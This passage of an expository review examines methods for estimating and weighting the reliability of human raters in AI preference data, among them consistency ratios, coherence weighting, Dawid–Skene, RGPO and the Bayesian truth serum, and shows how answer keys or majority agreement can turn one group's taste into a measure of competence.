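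Raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the others, and a rater's ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency instead of averaging out.

Strict raters might also look consistent only because their scores hit the top of the scale. Dividing by each rater's own variance removes part of this problem, because squeezing all of a rater's scores into a narrower range doesn't change the ratio. It doesn't help when scores pile up at 100. Suppose a theme contains five serious prompts that a typical rater would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the rater also scores five milder prompts that would typically get 10 to 50. A strict rater scores everything 40 points higher and a lenient rater 40 points lower, with scores capped at the ends of the scale.

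| Rater | Scores in the serious theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.06 |
| Lenient | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.74 |

Both raters apply a fixed standard perfectly, yet the strict one looks far more consistent. In a theme of mild prompts, the lenient rater would look more consistent. Strict raters probably benefit more in PluriHarms, because the themes include only prompts that three language models all linked to the same kind of harm, while the random groups draw on everything the person rated.

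The ratio also counts distinguishing between prompts as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 90 gets a better ratio than someone who separates the harmless ones from the dangerous ones. A fairer score would compare how much a rater's scores differ between prompts with how much they differ when the rater sees the same prompt again. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so nobody can calculate that score from it. The 13-point gap could reflect careless leniency, strict raters reaching the top of the scale, or both.

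Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a smaller number. They repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13 points are also the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about 6.6 points.

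Some flips would happen however the raters were divided, because PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design. Dropping a random half of the raters, or matching the two halves for strictness, would be a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

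The study tested whether rater traits predict inconsistency. Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained very little of it, so a questionnaire would not help a developer screen for inconsistent raters. In the study's PluriHarms model, about half of the variance left after accounting for traits was between harm themes and only about 11% was between raters, so one consistency weight per person would miss most of the variation.

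### When changing an answer is reasonable

Some inconsistency comes from thinking harder. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people repeated kidney allocation cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less stable when they found a case difficult, took longer to answer, or seemed to base their choices on more of the patients' features.

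A consistency weight could therefore favour people with simple rules. Someone who looks only at the years of life a transplant would add will give the same answer every time. Someone who also considers a patient's children, time on the waiting list and chance of rejecting the organ will hesitate over close cases and sometimes change their answer. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Keswani and colleagues inferred how many features people used from the choices themselves, and a person who answers at random can also appear to use many.

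Over the sessions, many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. A developer who rewards consistency would penalise the change in either case. Keswani and colleagues think a model should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from people working out what they care about. Choices alone can't show which kind of change occurred, so they recommend also collecting people's reasons.

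They also found that models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher when predicting the choices of the least stable participants than those of the most stable group. Answers that change are harder to predict whatever their quality, so the higher error rates don't mean those participants judged badly.

The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences matters here too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for people changing their choice when two replies are close in quality. Reducing such a rater's weight discards information, which isn't a concern with non-attitudes because they contain none.

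### Consistent misreadings

Consistency checks cannot detect a rater who applies a mistaken or unusual standard every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can give the same answers in every session while measuring something different from what the developer intended. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical tests of whether raters interpret a question differently.

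In an extreme case, a rater who always picks the longer reply will make the same choice when a comparison is repeated, the prompt is reworded or the replies are swapped. This rater will also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because length ranks the replies in a single order. If the developer weights by consistency, this rater will get more influence than a careful person who is unsure about close calls. Seed questions balanced for length would expose the habit quickly.

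### Coherence weighting in forecasting

The best evidence that internal consistency can reveal good judgment comes from studies of forecasting and general knowledge. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people for several related probabilities and adjusted each person's answers to fit the laws of probability. They then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment, and the combined forecasts were up to 30% better than a plain average.

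*The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes data from 58 students who answered questions on 60 topics across two experiments. On one topic, they gave four probabilities: that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, that it was one of the two, and that it was not Armstrong. Since both men can't have been first, the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of the two.

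Suppose a student says 70% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 90% for either. The first two add up to 120%, which is 30 points too much. The smallest adjustment that fixes this changes each answer by 10 points, to 60%, 40% and 100%. The student's incoherence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17.

One common formula sets the weight to e^(−β × incoherence), where the analyst chooses β. With β = 10, this student gets a weight of 0.18, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent student.

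The adjustment alone improves accuracy because the true answers obey the same law. Here it reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.35 to 0.32. Part of the 30% therefore comes from correcting each person's answers, though *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a further gain from weighting. Weighting also helped in a much larger study, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, which used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people.

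Collins and colleagues give two reasons why coherence can correlate with accuracy. In some tasks, such as updating a probability from statistics, getting the right answer requires following the laws of probability. In others, coherence is a sign of knowledge, because a student who knows that Armstrong was first can easily answer 100%, 0% and 100%. But a student who is certain it was Aldrin is just as coherent and gets the same full weight.

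They also found that coherence was less useful when the format made it too easy to achieve, and that the most extreme weights sometimes reduced accuracy. People's coherence on one task did little to predict their accuracy on another, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes to use a short logic test to weight raters on open-ended comparisons.

All these researchers could check their weights against known answers, such as who walked on the moon first or who won each state. Coherence was useful because it predicted accuracy on such questions. Preference labels about values can't be checked this way, and the logical constraints on them are much looser. If three replies have a true order from best to worst, seven of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices contain at least one mistake, and the cycle test detects only two of those seven.

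A developer can still test whether consistency is informative for its own raters by giving them repeated comparisons alongside seed questions and checking whether the more consistent raters also score better on the seeds. If they do, consistency could help set weights on similar comparisons. Otherwise, repeats are more useful for finding confusing questions and people who answer at random.

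## Estimating reliability from agreement among raters

When several raters judge the same pair of replies, a developer can use their disagreements to estimate how reliable each rater is. For example, a rater who always picks the longer reply will agree with their own earlier answers, but often not with other people's. This method needs no answer key, but it relies on the raters as a group, so it fails when most of them make the same mistake.

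### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases such as several doctors recording different answers about the same patient. Their model assumes that each item has one true answer that nobody observes, called the latent label. Each rater has a table of error rates, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the rater might give. The table can show biases that a single accuracy score would hide. For example, a rater who leans toward reply A might pick A 95% of the time when A is better, but pick reply B only 60% of the time when B is better.

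At the start, the analyst knows neither the true labels nor the tables, but could work out the tables from the labels by counting each rater's errors, or the labels from the tables by judging how much each vote is worth. The algorithm therefore starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the labels.

To guess the label of an item, the analyst calculates

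P(true answer is t) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, v_1) × C_2(t, v_2) × …

Here π_t is the share of items whose true answer is t, v_j is rater j's vote, and C_j(t, v) is the entry in rater j's table for voting v when the truth is t. The analyst updates the tables by recounting the votes with partial credit. If A has an 80% chance of being better, a vote for A counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error. The analyst repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

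This procedure is a form of expectation–maximization (EM). Each round leaves the recorded votes at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If A and B are equally likely to be better, and each rater errs equally often whichever is better, the labelling step is the log-odds vote using estimated accuracies instead of seed scores.

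### One round by hand

Suppose three raters each judge the same 20 pairs. All three agree on 8 pairs. Rater 3 disagrees with the other two on 6, rater 2 on 4 and rater 1 on 2. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that A and B win equally often in each group, so that a single accuracy describes each rater's whole table.

If the majority is always right, rater 1 is right on 18 of 20 pairs (90%), rater 2 on 16 (80%) and rater 3 on 14 (70%). Their odds of being right are therefore 9, 4 and 2.33. On the two pairs where rater 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds in favour of the majority are 4 × 2.33 / 9 = 1.04, a probability of 51%. The third column of the table shows the result for every group.

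The analyst then recalculates the accuracies from these probabilities. Rater 1 now gets about half credit for the two lone votes, and loses a little credit elsewhere because the majority is no longer certain to be right. The new accuracies are 89%, 76% and 63%, which produce the last column.

| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first guess | Second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 8 | 99% | 98% |
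| Rater 3 alone | 6 | 94% | 94% |
| Rater 2 alone | 4 | 84% | 82% |
| Rater 1 alone | 2 | 51% | 39% |

Rater 1 now outvotes the other two because of how often the raters agree, although nobody supplied a right answer. Rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 14 pairs and with rater 3 on 12, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 10, the number expected by chance.

If the analyst keeps going, rater 1's estimated accuracy rises to 100% and the others' fall to 70% and 60%. Twenty pairs are too few to treat any rater as infallible, so the analyst should shrink these estimates toward the pool's average, as with estimates from short seed tests.

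### What has to be true for it to work

The model assumes that every item has one true answer. If raters are choosing between a gold and a silver necklace, the algorithm still settles on one of them and counts everyone who prefers the other as mistaken, which can cost a whole group its influence because of its taste. (Some later models allow several consensus answers.)

The algorithm also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer reply, the other two are careful and right 90% of the time, and the longer reply is better in half the pairs. Because the three always agree with one another, the algorithm fits the votes best by treating the longer reply as the correct answer. It then estimates their accuracy at nearly 100% and the careful raters' accuracy at about 50%. Adding more pairs would reduce the uncertainty in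 these estimates without correcting them.

Finally, the raters must be better than chance on the whole. If an analyst reversed every latent label and swapped the rows of every table, the recorded votes would be as probable as before, so the analyst can't tell from the votes which version is right. Starting the estimation from the majority vote normally leads to the correct version, but it leads to the reversed one if most raters are systematically wrong.

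*REALM* simulates this failure. Three annotators labelled every question on a multiple-choice science test with four options. One was right 90% of the time, and the other two were each right 10% of the time. A model trained on the Dawid–Skene labels scored 19.4%, compared with 25% for guessing and 44.9% for a model trained on all the uncorrected labels. This is a harsh test because the two bad annotators were well below chance, although the paper calls them near-random.

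The basic model also does not account for item difficulty, so a rater who happens to get many close comparisons will disagree with others more often and look less reliable. In 2009, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added a difficulty for each item, which requires estimating more quantities.

This method also requires several people to label each pair. If only two people label a pair and they disagree, their votes can't show which of them is wrong. With one label per pair, as in Anthropic's project, there is no agreement to measure.

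### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (July 2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to language model training. They tested their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref, which has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs. The labels came from 227 raters, who gave about 184 each on average.

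RGPO first reduces each label to A, B or a tie, then runs the algorithm with a three-by-three table for each rater. It uses the most probable latent label as the training label and drops pairs where that label is a tie. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three entries for correct labels in that rater's table.

The second stage weights each remaining pair by how far its raters agree. Huang and colleagues set aside tie votes and calculate the share P of the vote for A, counting each rater in proportion to their reliability. They then calculate the entropy H, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split:

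H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

With the default setting, the pair's weight is (tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2. If four raters are equally reliable, a pair they all agree on gets a weight of 0.88, a pair they split three to one gets 0.59, and a pair they split evenly gets 0.50.

Reliability has little effect at this stage. If the lone dissenter in a three-to-one split scores 0.8 and the other three raters score 0.6, the weight falls only from 0.59 to 0.55. Reliabilities are rescaled within each pair, so four poor raters who agree get the same weight of 0.88 as four excellent ones. A rater's record matters mainly in the first stage, where it helps decide which reply wins and whether the pair is kept.

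The table shows what each stage contributed when Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref. The scores are percentages of comparisons won against a reference model, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 36.08 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights, without estimated labels | 35.77 | 42.5 |
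| Estimated labels, without agreement weights | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Both stages of RGPO | 38.30 | 46.6 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 50.82% to 51.95%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so that loss equals about six questions and Llama's gain about fifteen. Huang and colleagues report that Llama's gain is statistically significant. But Llama's Arena-Hard score also varied between 44.3% and 46.6% when they changed one setting in the weight formula, and the default setting scored highest.

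Across both models, two datasets and three training methods, RGPO raised the length-corrected score in all twelve comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in ten. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. Training Llama on the HelpSteer2 labels with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

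### How much comes from dropping contested pairs

RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% when Huang and colleagues combined the labels with equal weights. The RGPO run therefore trained on 7,424 pairs, 19% fewer than the 9,177 in the ordinary DPO run. This difference is enough to explain the roughly 19% cut in training time that Huang and colleagues present as a benefit of cleaner supervision.

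*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement among raters as a rough sign of how strong a preference is. On that view, a split vote can mean that two replies are about equally good. Dropping such pairs from the training data could therefore help even if all the raters were equally skilled.

Comparing RGPO with the removal of low-confidence labels gives some idea of the size of this effect. MultiPref's raters marked how sure they were of each label, and Huang and colleagues removed the 4% that raters had called unsure or a guess. Removing them produced 1.5 of the 2.9 points that RGPO gained on Arena-Hard, but only 0.5 of the 2.8 points it gained on AlpacaEval 2.

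The experiments don't include a model trained with equal trust in every rater but with as many contested pairs removed as RGPO removes. Without that comparison, the results support cleaning the data but provide much less evidence on whether the reliability estimates helped with the cleaning.

The results on HelpSteer2 are a further reason for doubt. Its public data don't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in the list, treating all the first labels as one rater's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. With DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 gains were 3.0 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen, slightly larger than on MultiPref, where the method used real rater identities.

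Huang and colleagues reply that the positions aren't arbitrary. For example, labels in the first three positions have higher average scores, and the sixth tends to show the smallest differences between replies. But even if positions carry some information, a developer can't use them to test or reward an individual rater's judgment. RGPO works about as well without rater identities, so most of its benefit may have little to do with who the raters are. The method that Cao and colleagues tested also gained about as much when it treated all labels as coming from one rater.

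### Who judges the benchmarks

On both benchmarks, a language model rather than a human compares the trained model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and picks the better one. Huang and colleagues name the two reference models but not the judge.

The choice of judge could matter in MultiPref, where each pair has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three open-weight language models judge a sample of these pairs. All three models agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two replies also reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

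Jha did not test the judges behind AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. If those judges also favor the crowdworkers' view, a training method that moves labels toward that view could score better without producing answers that experts would prefer. Cao and colleagues checked their own MultiPref experiment with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The gains were 4.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, close to the original 4.4 and 3.0. This is evidence that the gains don't depend on a quirk of one judge, but they could still come from a bias that language models share.

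### Whether the estimates follow expertise

MultiPref records which raters are experts, so it can be used to test reliability estimates easily. If the estimates measure skill, experts should score higher on average than crowdworkers. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report this comparison.

Jha's results give little reason to assume that experts would score higher than other raters. The two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, and a method that rewards agreement can't give people high scores if they often disagree with one another, however much they know.

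In 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs, or about 265. The Dawid–Skene model breaks such two-to-two splits using the raters' records on other pairs, which come from the same mixture of experts and crowdworkers. It might give more weight to the experts because they know more, or to the crowdworkers because their answers are easier to predict. We can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right, and some of the splits may reflect differences in taste.

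The two methods also score the same 227 people very differently. Huang and colleagues' reliability scores average 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Cao and colleagues' scores are mostly close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones, and the main group moves closer to 1 when the analyst starts from a more optimistic guess. The scales differ, since one method allows ties and the other measures agreement with the model in training. But a developer who put the scores into the log-odds formula would give a typical rater a weight of 0.6 using Huang and colleagues' scores and perhaps 3 using Cao and colleagues'.

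Huang and colleagues found that their lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. Those scores reflect the shortage of data more than the quality of the raters. Giving seed questions to a sample of MultiPref's raters would show which set of estimates, if either, predicts good judgment.

### Four other methods

Four other recent methods estimate reliability while they learn scores or train a model. Three are covered in earlier parts of this subject: Cao and colleagues' RE-PO, *REALM*, and the signed temperatures of Hosseini and colleagues. In the fourth, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), people compared photographs and reading passages.

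| Method | What it infers | Raters in the tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | One reliability per rater, and the chance that each label is right | Real, plus simulated errors | 3.0 to 4.4 points more wins than DPO on MultiPref |
| *REALM* | One reliability per rater | Real and simulated, on classification | 2.9 points above the next best method where real raters varied widely |
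| Shejole and colleagues | One temperature per rater, and one score per item | Real, plus simulated spammers | 0.2 and 1.6 points above equal weights |
| Hosseini and colleagues | One temperature per rater, and a reward model | Simulated only | Correct ranking in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones |

Unlike Dawid–Skene, all four can work when each item has only one label. They compare a rater's choices with scores or predictions learned from everyone's labels, rather than with other raters' labels for the same item.

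Cao and colleagues update a rater's reliability by averaging the probabilities that the rater's labels are right. To check the estimates, they reversed more and more of the labels in copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. But that test used random errors, which are the easiest kind to detect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

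Some of the labels that the method rejects are plainly bad. In one case, the prompt asked only for a category number from 1 to 14. The recorded winner gave the right number and then added a long series of invented problems, while the loser gave the number and a two-sentence explanation. Without any information about who had made the label, the method estimated a 3.7% chance that it was right.

The benefit depends on two settings, the initial reliability and how quickly the estimates change. With the best settings, Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. When Cao and colleagues changed either setting, the score was between 30.1% and 33.4%. Every version beat ordinary DPO, but a developer who hasn't tuned the settings on the benchmark should expect a smaller gain.

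*REALM* treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and estimates the proportions for each rater. On Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as personal attacks or not, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% with one label per comment. With all the labels for each comment, *REALM* reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for a majority vote.

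These pools, however, included only the annotators who agreed most and least with the known answers (150 of each for the Wikipedia comments), which makes good and bad raters much easier to tell apart than in a screened workforce. *REALM* made almost no difference on an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, where its results ranged from 0.2 points worse to 0.4 points better than the best alternative.

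Shejole and colleagues used the rater-temperature formula, with values from −1 for someone who reverses every preference to 1 for an ideal rater. In their larger dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the people's real ages determined the correct answers. Weighting workers by their learned temperatures ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for equal weighting. In the smaller dataset, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Learned temperatures got 69.6% of pairs right and equal weighting got 68.0%, while an older method that estimates how often each worker reverses their answer did slightly better than both, at 70.0%.

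The gain on the photographs was tiny because the organisers had already removed poor workers using gold questions, which were pairs of faces with a large age gap, leaving little for reliability estimates to correct. The temperatures became useful when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers. With spammers making up as much as 44% of the workforce, methods that model reliability held up much better than those that treat all workers alike.

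Hosseini and colleagues' method reverses the ranking when adversaries outnumber reliable raters. They tested every possible mix of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a simulated group of ten, 66 mixes in all. With equal numbers of reliable and adversarial raters, the method did no better than chance. Random raters made little difference unless there were many of them.

The method's perfect record with three reliable raters and one adversary also depended on starting with a reward model that scored everything at zero. When the model started with large random scores, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs, because raters who happened to agree with those scores gained trust early and kept it.

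### When the minority knows better

All these methods can mistake an informed minority for bad raters. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to avoid this, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

Suppose reply A cites a medical study that sounds convincing but doesn't exist. Of 100 raters, 70 choose A, and 30 notice that the study is fake and choose B. Those who choose A expect 90% of raters to agree with them. Those who choose B know that the citation is persuasive, so they expect 80% to choose A. The average prediction for B is therefore 13%, but 30% choose it. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, which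 here is B. A majority vote would choose A, and estimating reliability from agreement on many such pairs would lower the scores of the 30 raters who were right.

The rule works here because both groups expect most people to choose A, but only those who choose B see why the others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that the rule made fewer errors than majority voting on factual questions, such as whether a well-known city is its state's capital.

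The truth serum turns the same idea into a score for each person. The first part is

ln(actual share who gave your answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

In the example, this is 0.89 for people who chose B and −0.22 for those who chose A. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the whole vote, and is −0.03 for the B group and −0.15 for the A group. A developer could average a rater's total over many pairs and base the rater's weight on that average, without an answer key.

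The method is expensive because many people have to judge each pair, and each has to make a prediction as well as a choice. The four labels per pair in MultiPref would be far too few. The theory behind the score also assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and learn from their own opinion in the same way, which may not be true of raters from different countries. If the informed minority doesn't realise that it is a minority, its answer may not come out as surprisingly popular.

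The surprisingly popular rule still picks a winner on questions of taste, but the winner isn't a better judgment. Suppose 30% of raters prefer a gold necklace and 70% prefer a silver one. If gold's supporters predict that 40% will choose gold and silver's supporters predict 20%, the average prediction is 26%, so gold wins with its actual 30%. If the predictions are 45% and 30%, the average is 34.5%, and silver wins. The winner changes because the raters' predictions differ, although their preferences are the same in both cases.

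Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers to subjective questions. Under its assumptions, raters expect to score best by answering honestly. That could help a developer who wants raters to report their own preferences instead of guessing what the company wants to hear, but it gives no reason to weight one honest preference more than another.

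## How a group's taste can be scored as competence

Test scores can favour one group of raters over another even when both groups are equally careful. This happens when the people who supply the right answers share a taste, because raters with a different taste lose marks for it.

### When one group writes the answer key

Suppose 100 raters compare replies to people who describe a setback at work. The 40 raters in group A prefer replies that go straight to advice, and the 60 in group B prefer replies that begin with sympathy. The groups favour the same reply in 80% of comparisons, because one is plainly clearer or more accurate, and different replies in the other 20%. Each rater picks the reply their group favours 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time.

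Members of group A write the answer key for the seed questions, so raters in A score 90%. Raters in B score 90% on the 80% of questions where the groups agree but only 10% on the 20% where they differ, for an average of 74%. The log-odds rule then gives each A rater a weight of 2.20 and each B rater a weight of 1.05.

On a divided comparison, about 54 B raters and 4 A raters choose the sympathetic reply, which gives it 58% of the vote with equal weights. With the new weights it gets (54 × 1.05 + 4 × 2.20) / (60 × 1.05 + 40 × 2.20), or 43%, so the majority's choice loses. A reward model trained on the weighted labels would score advice 0.27 higher than sympathy, whereas with equal weights it would score sympathy 0.32 higher. If the developer first combined the votes into one label per pair, advice would win about 98% of the divided comparisons. Group A would need only 33 of the 100 raters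 to overturn the majority this way.

Some developers write the answer key themselves. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), researchers rated 20 comparisons and gave the same comparisons to 100 crowdworkers. They admitted 24 people to a pool of "super raters", partly because their ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own. This pool supplied training labels and evaluations in most of the experiments. The comparisons were about factual questions, which leave less room for taste than replies about a setback at work. For two of the evaluations, the researchers also recruited new people and screened them only with attention checks.

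The practice is common in research on argument quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in that field, lists agreement with experts among the main reasons for choosing annotators. Only five of the datasets had annotators chosen to balance social or political characteristics.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared how people of different identities judge toxic comments, and used 50 screening questions to choose the raters. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying, because including them would have meant declaring one answer correct.

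### Feeding the result back into the key

Suppose the developer then uses the weighted votes as the answer key for the next set of seed questions. The weighted vote gives the shared answer where the groups agree and almost always gives A's answer where they differ, so the new key nearly matches the old one. A's raters again score 90% and B's 74%, so the weights stay the same in every later round. The developer can truthfully say that all 100 raters voted on the key, although the original authors' taste still decides the divided questions.

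A pass mark changes the pool faster. On a 50-question test with ten divided questions and a pass mark of 80%, 99% of A's raters would pass but only 11% of B's. That would leave about 40 A raters and 7 B raters, and the sympathetic reply would get 22% of the vote on divided comparisons even if they all had equal weight. Recruiting replacements from the same population and giving them the same test would keep the pool about 85% A.

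Repeated rounds of weighting don't always favour the group that wrote the first key. If A had only 30 of the 100 raters, B's preferred sympathetic reply would still win the first weighted vote, with 52%. The next key would contain B's answers, and the two groups' scores would switch. B's answer would then get 76% of the weighted vote, compared with 66% if all votes counted equally. Further rounds settle on the taste of whichever group wins the first vote and exaggerate its lead.

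### When nobody writes a key

If the developer scores raters by how often they agree with the majority, the larger group scores higher. In the original pool of 40 raters from A and 60 from B, the majority chooses sympathy on divided comparisons, so B's raters score 90% and A's score 74%.

| Source of the scores | Weight of each A rater | Weight of each B rater | B's share of the vote on divided comparisons |
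|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| A's answer key | 2.20 | 1.05 | 43% |
| Agreement with the majority | 1.05 | 2.20 | 71% |

The Dawid–Skene model would reach much the same result.

A careless rater can outscore a careful member of the minority on such a test. If raters mark replies as safe or unsafe and the majority calls 80% of them safe, someone who clicks "safe" every time scores 80%. A careful rater from group A would score 74%.

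In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the share of items on which the groups disagreed rose, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers but stayed accurate for the majority's. One of these methods, MACE, estimates how often each annotator answers in earnest, and its estimates correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' true competence. The correlation was 0.81 for NUTMEG, which infers a separate answer for each group.

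Ivey and colleagues found similar correlations within the majority and within the minority, but this doesn't rule out a bias against the minority. A method that took 16 points off every minority annotator's score would leave their order and the correlation within the group unchanged.

### How much judgments vary with background

The two-group example is more extreme than the differences researchers usually find between demographic groups. In the example, two raters from the same group agree 82% of the time and two from different groups 69%, a gap of 13 points. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same gap was at most 3.1 points in three datasets of offensive language. No single characteristic, such as gender or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text.

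A gap of about 3 points would require groups A and B to differ on only 5% of comparisons. B's raters would then score 86% on A's key, and on comparisons where the groups differ, their answer would get 54% of the weighted vote instead of 58%. Using A's key would still give group A extra influence, but not enough to overturn the majority.

Even small differences between groups can affect a trained model. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging the labels of n people divides the variance from their individual quirks by n but leaves any systematic difference between groups in place. A bias that can't be detected in one person's labels can therefore shift the average of thousands.

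Earlier studies may have overstated these differences by treating many labels from the same person as independent evidence. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language in *Who and What?*, using a model that accounts for how strict or lenient each rater generally is. In two of the datasets, no personal characteristic had a clear overall effect, although an earlier analysis of one of them had found such effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that accounting for individual strictness may explain why the results differ. Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it could miss weak ones.

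Some rater characteristics did matter for particular texts. Older raters reacted more strongly to comments containing many hateful words, and women may have reacted more strongly to slurs about prostitution. In another dataset, the clearest personal predictor was how much people cared about protecting the vulnerable. A developer who compares only the average ratings of men and women, or of young and old people, could miss differences like these, which would still affect scores on a seed test that contained many such texts.

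In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to see less harm, and those who had experienced online abuse saw more. But the analysis adjusted only for differences between prompts, not for some raters being stricter than others, so its significance tests overstate how certain the trait effects are.

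The differences can be larger for images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for people aged 18–27 compared with those aged 44 and over.

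Rastogi and colleagues then simulated safety reviews by panels of five people. Among the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters usually flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters usually passed. That is about 6%, close to the milder version of the two-group example. The researchers had chosen images that divided trained reviewers, so ordinary images would probably produce fewer such disagreements.

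Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that majority voting silences minority groups. One of their main examples is *Jury Learning* (2022), a system that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets a developer choose the make-up of a jury. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. This effect is substantial, but it comes from deliberately choosing different juries. The smaller differences in the other studies suggest that many of the opinions lost in a majority vote are held by individuals rather than by a demographic group as a whole.

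Nearly all of this research concerns harm and offence. *Beyond Consensus* notes that raters' backgrounds often don't explain their differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. In everyday comparisons of helpfulness, the important divisions may follow stylistic preferences, such as a preference for advice or sympathy, which demographic surveys don't record.

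### Language, schooling and practice with tests

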